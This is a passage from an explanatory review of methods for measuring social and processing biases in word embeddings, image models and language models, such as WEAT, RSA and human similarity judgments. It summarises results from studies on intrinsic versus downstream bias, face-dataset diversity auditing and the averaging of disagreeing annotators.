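| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

They also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embeddings, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list.

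The effects in the last two columns of the table agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable. The subjects of a WEAT are words, not people, so the 1.81 for careers does not mean that the embeddings are more sexist than the 39,000 people. The paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the test to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differ. These writers are not a representative sample of any population, and the draft suggests that they are disproportionately American.

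### What a large effect size can mean

Dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about how big the differences are. If the four scores in the example were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.67. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate. Its maximum is 2, and several of the results in the table are close to that.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the effect size either. If all four names scored 0.2 higher, they would all be closer to the pleasant words, but the test would give the same result. The effect size therefore doesn't show whether a group's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. In the last row of the table, young and old people's names are both closer to pleasant words, so the embeddings represent old people's names as less pleasant than young people's, but not as unpleasant.

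According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and others proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Its results also depend on which words are chosen and how common they are. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues computed WEAT scores from social media posts in different metropolitan areas. The scores correlated with regional anti-Black bias, but only through how often the names occurred. Caliskan and colleagues had already dropped some African American names from their test because the names were too rare in the text.

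Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings associated 50 occupations with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each occupation who were women. If "nurse" is close to "woman", the distance might reflect a stereotype about what women should do, a fact about who works in hospitals, or both. A translation program that turns every nurse into a woman would be biased either way, but a program that estimates staffing might need the information about who works in hospitals.

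### Do image models have the same associations?

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) applied the same formulas to pictures. They tested iGPT and SimCLRv2, two models trained without labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Pictures of men and women replaced the names, and pictures of offices and homes replaced the words for career and family.

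| Association | Effect size, iGPT | Effect size, SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 1.26 | −0.19 |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | −0.62 | −0.57 |

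Eight of the 15 tests showed a human-like bias in at least one model, counting two versions of the weapons test separately. The threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1), but eight is clearly more than the three or so expected by chance if the models had no such associations and their results were independent. Steed and Caliskan also ran 1,000 tests on randomly mixed pictures, and 10.3% gave false positives, about the expected rate.

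A negative result like the one in the last row means little. Both models showed the opposite bias from people, but not significantly, and the test used only six pictures per group. Steed and Caliskan attribute the failed tests to small samples and do not take them as evidence that the models are unbiased.

The two models learned from the same photographs but had different associations, so the data cannot be the only cause. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran 39 association tests on each of 11 models that shared an architecture and training photographs but had learned from different tasks. At *p* < 0.01, a model trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated showed no biases. Contrastive models, which learn to give altered copies of one picture similar representations and different pictures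 dissimilar ones, showed between 8 and 12 biases.

More accurate models do not necessarily have more biases. NPID, a contrastive model, classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately (57%) as ODC (58%), a model trained by grouping pictures into clusters, but ODC showed only two biases. The rotation model's lack of detected biases may not be reassuring, though. If it also failed to associate flowers with pleasantness, it may not represent pleasantness at all, in which case it couldn't associate any group with it.

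### Comparing a model with an idealized pattern

RSA can also compare a model with an idealized pattern, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with Schwartz's circle. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) used this kind of comparison to look for biases against Black women. According to the theory of intersectionality, race and sex can combine to produce forms of discrimination that neither produces alone. The theory predicts that people will implicitly think of "woman" as White and of "Black" as male.

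To test the first prediction, Lepori wrote down two extreme patterns. In one, Black women's names belong with female words and White women's names do not. In the other, the roles are reversed. A dissimilarity of 0 means that two items belong together:

| Pair | Black women's names go with female words | White women's names go with female words |
|---|---|---|
| Latonya and "woman" | 0 | 1 |
| Emily and "woman" | 1 | 0 |
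| Latonya and Emily | 1 | 1 |

Neither pattern will fit a real model well, so Lepori tested which fits better. The test drew ten names from each group and ten female words, computed the dissimilarities between the model's representations of all 30 items, and correlated them with each pattern. Repeating this with 100 random draws showed whether one pattern consistently fit better.

The two patterns differ only for the 200 pairs that combine a name with a female word. The other 235 pairs affect both correlations equally and cancel out when the two are compared. Lepori's method therefore tests whether the female words are closer to one group of names or the other, much as WEAT does, but it uses ranks and needs no second set of attribute words. The algebra also converts the gap between the correlations into ranks. If the 435 pairs are ordered from most to least similar, the last column shows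 about how many places lower the pairs involving Black women are, on average, than those involving the other group.

| Model and items | Concept | Compared with | Fit, Black women with concept | Fit, other group with concept | Places further down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names | Female | White women | 0.09 | 0.67 | 157 |
| GloVe, names | Black | Black men | 0.17 | 0.30 | 34 |
| BERT, sentences | Female | White women | 0.05 | 0.11 | 16 |
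| BERT, sentences | Black | Black men | 0.25 | 0.29 | 10 |

So both models represented Black women as less feminine than White women and less Black than Black men. BERT, an early language model, represents a word differently depending on its sentence, so Lepori could replace names with phrases such as "The Black woman is here". All four differences are statistically significant, but those for BERT are small. The 100 draws also overlap heavily. In the GloVe test of the concept "Black", for example, each draw took ten words from a list of twelve. Significance therefore shows that the result holds for these words, but is little evidence that it holds for others.

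Lepori first checked whether the representations of names reflected gender. In GloVe, female words were closer to Black women's names than to Black men's names, as expected. In BERT, they were closer to Black men's names, although BERT passed the same check for White names. BERT's representations of Black women's names were apparently too poor to test for anything subtler, which is itself a worrying difference between the groups.

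The large GloVe result might also be due to word frequency. If Black women's names are rarer in the training text, they might be further from all common words, including male ones. Lepori's experiments did not include a comparison with male words, which would have tested this. The BERT sentences avoid names, but "Black" might likewise be further than "White" from any word for a person.

### Planting a bias on purpose

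Nobody knows exactly which biases a model has learned from web text, so researchers can't check whether a test has found the right ones. But they can train a network on data with a bias they added themselves.

*InsideBias* (2020) compared networks trained on biased and unbiased data. Some learned to recognize digits from images with a skewed mix of colors, and their activations tended to be higher for the favored color. Others learned to recognize gender from the faces of a single ethnic group, and did better on that group than on others. Training on all the groups narrowed the gap. The bias affected activations inside the networks, but *InsideBias* measured their strength, not the distances between representations.

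*Interpreting Bias in the Neural Networks* (Bangaru, Baru and Chakravarthula, 2022) used CKA to measure the similarity between layers of networks trained on three deliberately biased sets of images. But it compared training objectives and had no matching network trained on unbiased images, so it can't show which features of the similarity pattern come from the bias.

A clearer test comes from O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained small networks to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. In a fraction *b* of the training images, squares were always on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the rest, the position was random, so it still matched the pattern a third of the time. The share of images that followed the pattern was therefore

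$$b+\frac{1-b}{3}$$

O'Mahony and colleagues then computed the similarity between the representations of each pair of images in a set of 1,000 test images. They sorted the similarity matrix first by shape and then by position. If a network represents position, images with the shape in the same place will have similar representations, and bands will appear in the matrix sorted by position.

| Bias level *b* | Training images that follow the pattern | Accuracy on unbiased test images | Matrix sorted by shape | Matrix sorted by position |
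|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | High | Clear blocks | No pattern |
| 0.4 | 60% | Higher than without bias | Clear blocks, except for hearts | Faint bands |
| 0.5 | 67% | Highest | Clearer blocks | Some pattern |
| 0.7 | 80% | Reduced | Less clear | More pattern |
| 0.9 | 93% | Near chance | No clear pattern | Clear pattern |

At a bias level of 0.4, the similarities already show that the network represents position, but its accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. This is the best evidence here that distances can reveal a bias before ordinary testing does. Detecting bias this way would matter for a hiring model that had learned to use a feature correlated with sex but still chose well on average.

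However, average accuracy is a crude test of behavior. O'Mahony and colleagues also looked at six images that the same network classified as square or non-square with very low confidence. Three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually were. Looking at uncertain cases therefore revealed the bias in the network's output scores too. The researchers knew to sort by position, and they judged the bands by eye. Someone auditing a real model has to guess which attribute to look for, and would want a numerical measure. Lepori's approach could provide one by correlating the matrix with a pattern in which only position matters.

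### Why distances and behavior can come apart

A later experiment in the same paper shows that behavior can change while the distances stay the same. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, only 1% of which showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 95.4%, but its accuracy for the worst combination of sex and hair color was only 47.8%. They then retrained only the final layer, which left the distances unchanged, mostly on photographs that went against the link between hair color and sex. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell to 90.9%.

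Only the final layer changed, learning to give less weight to the misleading features. Everything before it was frozen, so the representations fed into it stayed the same. Any bias score based on the distances between them would have stayed the same too.

Conversely, a feature can determine a network's answers while contributing very little to the distances between its representations, as Lampinen and colleagues showed. A low bias score therefore does not prove that a network behaves fairly. Lepori likewise warns that RSA can provide evidence that a bias exists, but not evidence that there is none.

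### Do bias scores predict biased behavior in practice?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Many researchers had tried to make language software fairer by reducing WEAT scores, but the team knew of no study that had checked whether this worked.

The study used two applications, one that detected hate speech in English and Spanish and one that worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", for example, "she" must be the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes may pick the nurse. The behavioral measure was the gap in performance between groups. If a system found the right person in 80% of the sentences that fit a stereotype and 60% of those that broke one, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

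The team then raised and lowered the bias in the embeddings in two ways. One method changed the training text by removing some sentences that fit or broke stereotypes. The other changed finished embeddings by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart. After each change, they measured the WEAT score again, trained the application on the new embeddings, and measured its performance gap.

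Across hundreds of trained models, the two measures did not correlate reliably. The correlation was moderate in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test applications directly instead of relying on WEAT.

The blond-hair experiment suggests one reason. The applications kept the embeddings fixed but trained further layers on top of them, and those layers could learn to rely on a stereotype or ignore it. The two tests may also have measured different things. A WEAT score about careers and family may have little to do with whether a hate-speech detector misses abuse of women.

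*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) addresses the second problem by taking the association test's words from the behavioral test. For example, if the behavioral test uses sentences about stereotypically male and female jobs, the association test measures the same jobs. Still, the internal scores were trustworthy in some settings but not in others, so mismatched words are probably only part of the reason the two tests correlate weakly.

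A reported correlation between internal bias and something "downstream" may concern how well a model performs rather than how fairly it treats people. One example is the correlation in the title of *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text.

### Do tuned language models act on the stereotypes they know?

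Word embeddings are an old technology, and today's chatbots have been extensively trained in how to answer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, associate Chilean surnames with social class, and whether this affects their decisions. Some surnames are concentrated in Santiago's wealthy neighborhoods, so a surname is a real but unreliable indicator of class.

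To measure the association, Abdullah X gave the models a surname and had them divide 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Name rarity is a problem in tests with GloVe names, but it alone does not explain this result, because elite surnames also got more points than equally unfamiliar names with no particular status.

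DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.7 Max and the two GPT models declined to answer every time they were given the option. Three of these four had shown a significant association when forced to answer, so they had evidently learned the stereotype and also learned not to express it when they could decline.

For the decisions, the models scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared several times with the same qualifications but a different surname. Five models met the study's criterion for practically no effect, a difference between elite and common surnames of less than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant preference for elite names, of about 0.095 standard deviations, although it had one of the weakest associations. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but essentially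 no preference.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on decisions at only 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes both a strong link and none. Hardly any of the models favored elite surnames, so there was also very little discrimination to predict. A strong association might still be a useful warning sign in a future model that did discriminate. The study shows only that a model can encode a stereotype without acting on it.

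Abdullah X inferred the associations from the models' answers to forced choices, not from the distances between their internal representations. A model that gives elite surnames 62 more points must store the association somewhere, but the surnames need not lie close to "prestigious university" in its activations.

The absence of discrimination may not extend to other settings. Abdullah X cites two studies from 2024 in which applicants' names affected language models' hiring decisions or salary recommendations, and in one of them the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt. Each Chilean applicant also came with four pieces of relevant evidence. A model given almost no information about two applicants might rely more on their surnames to choose between them.

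## Can human judgments show where a model or dataset is skewed?

Association tests such as WEAT look for associations that psychologists have already found in humans, so a model shows bias on them when it resembles people. Researchers can also look for bias where a model departs from human judgments. They have found a processing bias in image models this way, and two teams have used human judgments to measure the variety in a set of pictures of people.

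### Breaking a similarity score into dimensions

An RSA score measures how much two systems agree, but not what they agree about. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) worked out which properties of objects explain each system's choices. For the human data, they used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a later, larger version of Hebart and colleagues' collection. They simulated the same task for the image classifier VGG-16. For any three photographs, they found the pair whose activations in the network's second-to-last layer had the highest inner product, and recorded the third photograph as the odd one out. Simulated choices are easy to generate, so they used 13 photographs of each object and 20 million triplets.

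From each set of choices, they fitted a table that scores every image on a limited number of dimensions. If *w<sub>id</sub>* is the score of image *i* on dimension *d*, the similarity of two images is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_d w_{id}\,w_{jd}$$

and the probability of each choice follows from the three similarities, as in the lizard, dog and fern example. Two constraints make the dimensions easier to interpret. Scores can't be negative, so one dimension never cancels out another. The fitting also favors scores of zero, because most objects have only a few notable properties. A spoon is metallic, but it isn't furry or edible. The result was 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The dimensions come without names, so people looked at the images that scored highest on each one and described what they had in common.

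An invented example shows what this adds to a single score. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "green". People give a frog and a lizard 2 for "animal" and 0.5 for "green", while the network gives them 0.5 and 2. A fire engine scores zero on both. Deleting one dimension at a time shows how much each choice depends on it:

| Dimensions used | Chance that people pick the fire engine | Chance that the network does |
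|---|---|---|
| Both | 97% | 97% |
| Only "animal" | 96% | 39% |
| Only "green" | 39% | 96% |

With both dimensions, people and the network make the same choice equally often, but for different reasons. Their choices would differ if the three items were a frog, a brown dog and a cucumber. With scores of the same kind, people would pick the cucumber and the network the dog, each 96% of the time.

### People rely on meaning, networks on appearance

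Mahner and colleagues found this kind of difference in the real data, even though the similarity matrices for people and VGG-16 correlated moderately, at 0.55. Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly about meaning, or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being an animal or a food, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed, such as being round, stringy, or both green and organic. People and the network sometimes picked the same odd one out because of different dimensions, as in the fire engine example.

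There were only two raters, but a check using text embeddings instead gave a similar pattern. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, including CLIP, which might have been expected to do better because it learns from captions. This visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers.

Human and network dimensions with the same label could also differ. Mahner and colleagues first checked the network's dimensions by mapping which parts of a photograph raised a dimension's score, generating new images to maximize that score, and editing the color, shape or background of existing images. All three checks largely supported the labels people had given. Only the direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's versions followed the labeled property less consistently. An auditor who examined only the network might therefore have concluded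 that its concept of "animal" was much like people's.

This is a processing bias. Mahner and colleagues tested objects, not the treatment of people, so they did not look for a social bias.

Language models may also differ from people in how they group words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and others that derived 66 dimensions each for people, ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal model Gemini Pro Vision, and found strong alignment between them. But *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) looked at triplets on which language models consistently disagreed with most people. The paper raises the possibility, based on a small set of examples, that people sometimes group words by association, such as "cat" with "meow", where the models group them by type, such as "cat" with "rat".

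In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the difference. For each human choice, they deleted dimensions one at a time to find the one that mattered most. They then had a language model write an explanation based on that dimension, and trained three multimodal Qwen models on both the explanation and the choice. The trained models matched 56% to 57% of human choices on new triplets, which was an improvement but still well below the ceiling of about 68% that Avitan and Golan estimated for choices of this kind.

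### Learning how faces vary without labeling them

To check whether a collection of portraits is skewed, an auditor would normally count how many show women, older people or members of each ethnic group. But most collections come from the web without this information. Guessing it from the pictures can introduce new biases, laws restrict collecting demographic data, and a label such as "dark" for skin tone hides large differences within the category. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, avoided these labels by asking people only which of three faces looked least like the other two.

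The dataset contains 638,180 such choices among 4,921 faces, made by 1,645 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers were told to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background. Andrews and colleagues also recorded who made each choice and that person's self-reported age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity.

They trained an image network to give each face *i* a score *w<sub>id</sub>* on every dimension, and gave each annotator *a* a set of weights *m<sub>ad</sub>* between 0 and 1, called a mask, for how much each dimension matters to that person. The similarity of two faces for that annotator is

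$$s_a(i,j)=\sum_d m_{ad}^2\,w_{id}\,w_{jd}$$

where any negative score counts as zero. Take three faces: an elderly person with a wide face, an elderly person with a narrow one, and a young person with a wide one. Let each "elderly" or "wide" score be 2 where it applies and 0 otherwise. An annotator with a weight of 0.9 for age and 0.3 for width would pick the young person 91% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights would pick the elderly person with the narrow face just as often.

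Training adjusts the network and the masks together to minimize

$$-\sum \ln p_a+\alpha_1\sum_i\lVert w_i^{+}\rVert_1+\alpha_2\sum_{i,d}\max(0,-w_{id})+\alpha_3\sum_a\lVert\phi_a\rVert_2^2$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, so the first term rewards correct predictions. The second term sums the positive scores *w*<sup>+</sup>, which favors describing each face with few dimensions. The third penalizes negative scores. The last term keeps the masks from becoming extreme by penalizing large values of φ, the unrestricted numbers that the model converts into weights between 0 and 1. The constants α set the strength of each penalty.

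A version without masks needed only 22 of the 128 available dimensions, and eight of these nearly duplicated another. People's descriptions of how the faces changed along each dimension matched familiar categories such as male, female, Black, White, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young, as well as features such as a long face or facial hair. Smiling also appeared, although the annotators were supposed to ignore expressions.

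### Does the face model work on new faces?

Andrews and colleagues tested the model on new triplets of the original faces, then on every triplet of 56 faces it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each model predicted. Guessing would predict 33%.

| Model and what it learned from | New triplets of known faces | New faces |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgments, with masks | 67.4% | 61.7% |
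| Similarity judgments, without masks | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| An eighth of the judgments, without masks | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Labels for age, gender and ethnicity (FairFace) | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| Labels for 40 facial attributes (CelebA) | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Identities of individuals (CASIA-WebFace) | 51.6% | 46.1% |

Always giving the majority's answer would have been right 65.5% of the time on the known faces. The model with masks could do slightly better because it predicted different answers for different people. Only the models in the first three rows were trained on this task, so they beat the others, as expected. Their advantage carried over to new faces, which is the more useful result.

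For auditing, the important question is whether the dimensions can show that one collection is less balanced than another. Andrews and colleagues took six datasets with known labels and drew subsets of 100 images with different proportions of, for example, men and women. If a share *r* of a subset belongs to one group, the true disparity is

$$\Delta=|2r-1|$$

which is 0 for an even split and 0.4 for 70 men and 30 women. To estimate it without labels, they scored the images on the relevant dimension and computed how similar the scores were across all pairs. A balanced subset has more mixed pairs, 2,500 for a 50–50 split compared with 900 for a 90–10 split, so its average similarity should be lower. The estimates correlated strongly with the true disparities and were about as good as those from models trained on labels.

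The method removes the need to label each image but still relies on demographic categories. Someone has to choose the dimension that corresponds to gender, and scores on that dimension can also be used to classify individuals by gender. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that others could extract such classifiers from their data, and they oppose using them for social categories. They also used labels, which other people or software had inferred from the pictures, to balance the 4,921 faces across 56 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity.

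An even split is also not always the right target. A dataset for training a medical tool, for example, may need to include a rare condition more often than it occurs in the population. If a difference is missing from the original faces, or the annotators don't notice it, the model isn't trained to capture it.

### Annotators are not interchangeable

Most datasets combine everyone's answers as if it did not matter who gave them. Andrews and colleagues tested whether it matters by randomly swapping the annotators assigned to the 80,300 judgments of new faces. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. The model that ignored differences between annotators reached 57.5%, so using the wrong person's mask was worse than using none.

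The masks also contained information about people's backgrounds. For each characteristic, the team took the two largest groups, such as Americans and Indians, and trained a simple classifier to tell their members apart using only the masks. Given one person from each group, the classifier would rank the two correctly 86% to 88% of the time for nationality and ancestry, compared with 50% by chance. This test included only people who had made at least 200 judgments.

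So an audit based on these judgments could give different results with different annotators. If few annotators come from a region, their judgments will provide little information about which differences people there notice. Andrews and colleagues concede that their pool was unbalanced, which they attribute to recruiting through Mechanical Turk. The masks at least let researchers examine the effect, which an average would hide.

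### More varied search results

Google researchers used a similar approach to diversify image search. A search for "bride" can return nine very similar women even when more varied pictures are available. *Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) describes how two common fixes can fail. Favoring any visual difference may only vary the backgrounds, while favoring a fixed list of attributes, usually skin tone and gender expression, misses differences such as disability or cultural dress.

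The PATHS method starts from CoCa, a model that places images and text in a shared space of 1,408 dimensions. The researchers combined nouns such as "doctor" with adjectives describing people, and kept the 12 dimensions along which the resulting phrases varied most. They then removed variation due to backgrounds and adjusted the space using 30,000 triplets of photographs. Four annotators, one each in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, picked the person who seemed most different in each triplet.

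To build a page of results, the system adds one image at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}+\alpha\times\text{difference from the images already chosen}$$

The main tests used α = 0.5. Annotators compared each method's nine images with the nine most relevant ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they found the method's images more diverse, minus the percentage in which they found them less diverse. One dataset came from searches for occupations and included many drawings and pictures in which people were barely visible. The other consisted mostly of close-ups of people, and the team had added variety to it.

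| Basis for diversifying | Occupations | Diverse people |
|---|---|---|
| Random differences | 4.2 | 23.8 |
| Skin tone and gender expression | 31.2 | 42.1 |
| All visual differences (CoCa) | −30.5 | 55.6 |
| PATHS without human judgments | 28.2 | 52.2 |
| PATHS | 57.9 | 53.9 |

PATHS was the only method that did well on both datasets. For "bride", it promoted pictures of a woman in traditional Chinese dress and a woman in a wheelchair, while the method based on skin tone and gender expression tended to add pictures with more men. In a direct comparison, annotators also preferred PATHS to that method, by 33.5 points for occupations and 13.6 for diverse people.

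How much the human judgments contributed is less clear. For occupations, they appear to double the score from 28.2 to 57.9. But when annotators compared the two versions of PATHS directly, the full version won by only 0.8 points for occupations and 1.3 for diverse people. Most of its advantage over fixed categories could therefore come from the text-based step. The adjusted space still got at least one comparison wrong in 66% of held-out triplets. The same pool of eight annotators supplied both the training judgments and the final ratings, so the results show that PATHS produced what these eight people consider diverse.

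The annotators gave gender expression much more weight than skin tone. In 100 triplets, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. The annotators chose the person with the different gender expression 81 times and the person with the different skin tone 11 times. In two further triplets, they found a woman in a hijab more different than a woman with another skin tone. Srinivasan and colleagues regard the ability to reproduce such preferences as a strength of PATHS. It could also be a weakness, since a system that learns to give skin tone less weight may accept nine light-skinned people in varied clothing as diverse.

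### Judgment errors in people and chatbots

Human answers can also provide a baseline for errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered* (Zhou, April 2026) compared younger people, older people and three Chinese language models on 72 everyday scenarios covering 58 such biases. The scenarios fell into five groups: calculation, belief, information, social and memory. Zhou first checked the questionnaire on 330 people aged 18 to 71, then used another 110 younger and older adults as the reference population.

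Zhou correlated the answers to different scenarios and measured how strongly the five groups were connected:

| Respondents | Average connection | Most central group |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 0.107 | Calculation |
| Older adults | 0.150 | Social |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 0.055 | Social |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.036 | Social |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.097 | Belief |

In all three models, the information group was almost unconnected to the rest. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Zhou concludes that people combine different kinds of reasoning flexibly, whereas the models' reasoning is fragmented and rigid.

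The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek R1's average is close to that of the younger adults, and the study gives no margins of error. Human answers vary partly because people differ from one another, while each model is a single system, so a model's lower variation does not show that its reasoning is rigid. Low variation can also reduce the correlations, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of rankings.

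The questionnaire is not very coherent for people either. With 72 items, its reliability score of 0.714 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.03. Zhou calls the method RSA, but the similarity matrices come from answers instead of internal states, and the study does not report a correlation between the human and model matrices. The study is therefore better evidence of how three older models answer these scenarios than of how they represent them.

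Zhou also told the models to act as a senior cognitive scientist and to avoid biases. Accuracy rose from 49% to 78% for DeepSeek V3 and from 70% to 85% for DeepSeek R1. Zhou reports that the connections between the models' answers also became slightly more like people's. But accuracy and similarity to people are different goals, because people make these errors and a model that stopped making them altogether would answer less like a person.

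### A difference from people is not the same as unfairness

Comparing a model or dataset with human judgments can show where it differs from the people who made those judgments, but not where it shares their unfairness. If annotators and a search engine both give too little weight to skin tone, they will agree, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

A model's difference from human judgments may even be an improvement, because those judgments can themselves be biased. The 66 human dimensions that E and colleagues used to train their models include one named "feminine (stereotypical)". A model that did not group objects by this stereotype would match people's choices less well, and training it to match them better could teach it the stereotype.

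The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether a model is biased. If a network relies more on appearance than people do, an auditor could photograph people from different groups who do the same job, varying the clothing and the setting, then check whether the network makes more mistakes about one group. That test needs a standard of fairness, such as equal error rates, which similarity judgments don't provide.

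No one appears to have documented using these methods to audit a deployed system. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a search engine by choosing from sets of about 100 images. Andrews and colleagues released their data for noncommercial research only, and their documentation rules out using it to develop or improve facial recognition.

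## If people are biased and disagree, whose representations should a model match?

Using human judgments as the standard for a model raises two problems. People hold stereotypes, so a model that closely matches their judgments may reproduce those stereotypes. People also disagree, so a developer has to decide whose judgments to use and how to combine them.

### One score for two aims

The two uses of representational alignment can conflict. A model should share people's sense of which actions are alike so that it can learn their values, but sharing their stereotypes would make it unfair. A human similarity matrix can contain both, and a single alignment score doesn't separate them.

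Suppose a fifth of the variance in people's similarity ratings comes from a stereotype that is unrelated to everything else in the ratings. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly has a Pearson correlation of 1 with them. A model that reproduces everything except the stereotype gets

$$\sqrt{1-0.2}\approx 0.89$$

A third model might have the stereotype but lack an equally large part of people's moral understanding, and it would also score 0.89. A developer who picks the model with the highest score gets one with the stereotype. From the scores alone, the developer can't tell which of the other two models is fairer and which has less moral understanding.

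Wynn and colleagues gave their learners actions that leave little room for stereotypes about social groups, so their results don't show how often the conflict would arise in practice. But Caliskan and colleagues found human stereotypes even in ordinary word embeddings.

### Four ways to avoid inheriting bias

A developer could match people only on chosen concepts, such as harm and honesty, and leave the rest of the model's representations alone. This avoids copying stereotypes unrelated to those concepts. However, a stereotype can be part of the concept itself, for instance if people see the same outburst as more threatening from a Black man than from a White one. Concepts also affect each other inside models. Cho and colleagues found that moral content changed models' ratings of grammar and prices, so training on one concept may unintentionally alter others.

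Developers could also correct the human data first, for example by deleting the "feminine (stereotypical)" dimension from the data that E and colleagues used, though other dimensions may still carry some of the same information. They would also have to decide which associations are unacceptable, and Atari, Xue and colleagues point out in *Which Humans?* (2023) that societies differ considerably in what they regard as harmful or offensive. The noise ceiling also no longer applies to edited data, because no group of people gave those answers.

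The developer could instead ask for considered judgments, the ones people stand by after reflecting and hearing objections. These are probably closer to what people mean by their values than a quick rating on a slider, but they take much longer to collect. Each rater in Wynn and colleagues' study judged 140 pairs, which would take days if every pair needed a discussion. Reflection doesn't guarantee agreement either, and some people will still defend their prejudices afterward.

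Finally, developers could use the comparison only to diagnose problems, not to train models. A model would then learn no stereotypes from the similarity data, although it could still have learned some from its training text. But developers would lose benefits such as the resistance to adversarial prompts that Li and colleagues achieved by training on human moral categories.

Whichever option a developer chooses, a separate test of fairness is still necessary, because a rising similarity score is compatible with a growing bias.

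### What averaging does when groups differ

Even people without prejudices could organize the same actions differently. This invented example uses four actions: lying to a stranger, lying to your brother, mocking a stranger and mocking your brother. One group of people sorts them by what was done, and an equally large group sorts them by who it was done to. The numbers are similarity ratings from 0 to 100.

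| Pair | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a stranger; lying to your brother | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Mocking a stranger; mocking your brother | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Lying to a stranger; mocking a stranger | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Lying to your brother; mocking your brother | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Lying to a stranger; mocking your brother | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lying to your brother; mocking a stranger | 10 | 10 | 10 |

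The two groups' matrices have a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with each other, and their average has a correlation of 0.5 with each group's matrix. If models are scored against the average, a model that copied it would get a perfect score even though nobody sees the actions that way, while a model that exactly matched everyone in the first group would get only 0.5.

If the groups differ in size, the average has the majority's ordering. It correlates at 0.87 with the majority and at 0 with the minority, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, and the score doesn't show that the minority's ordering was overridden.

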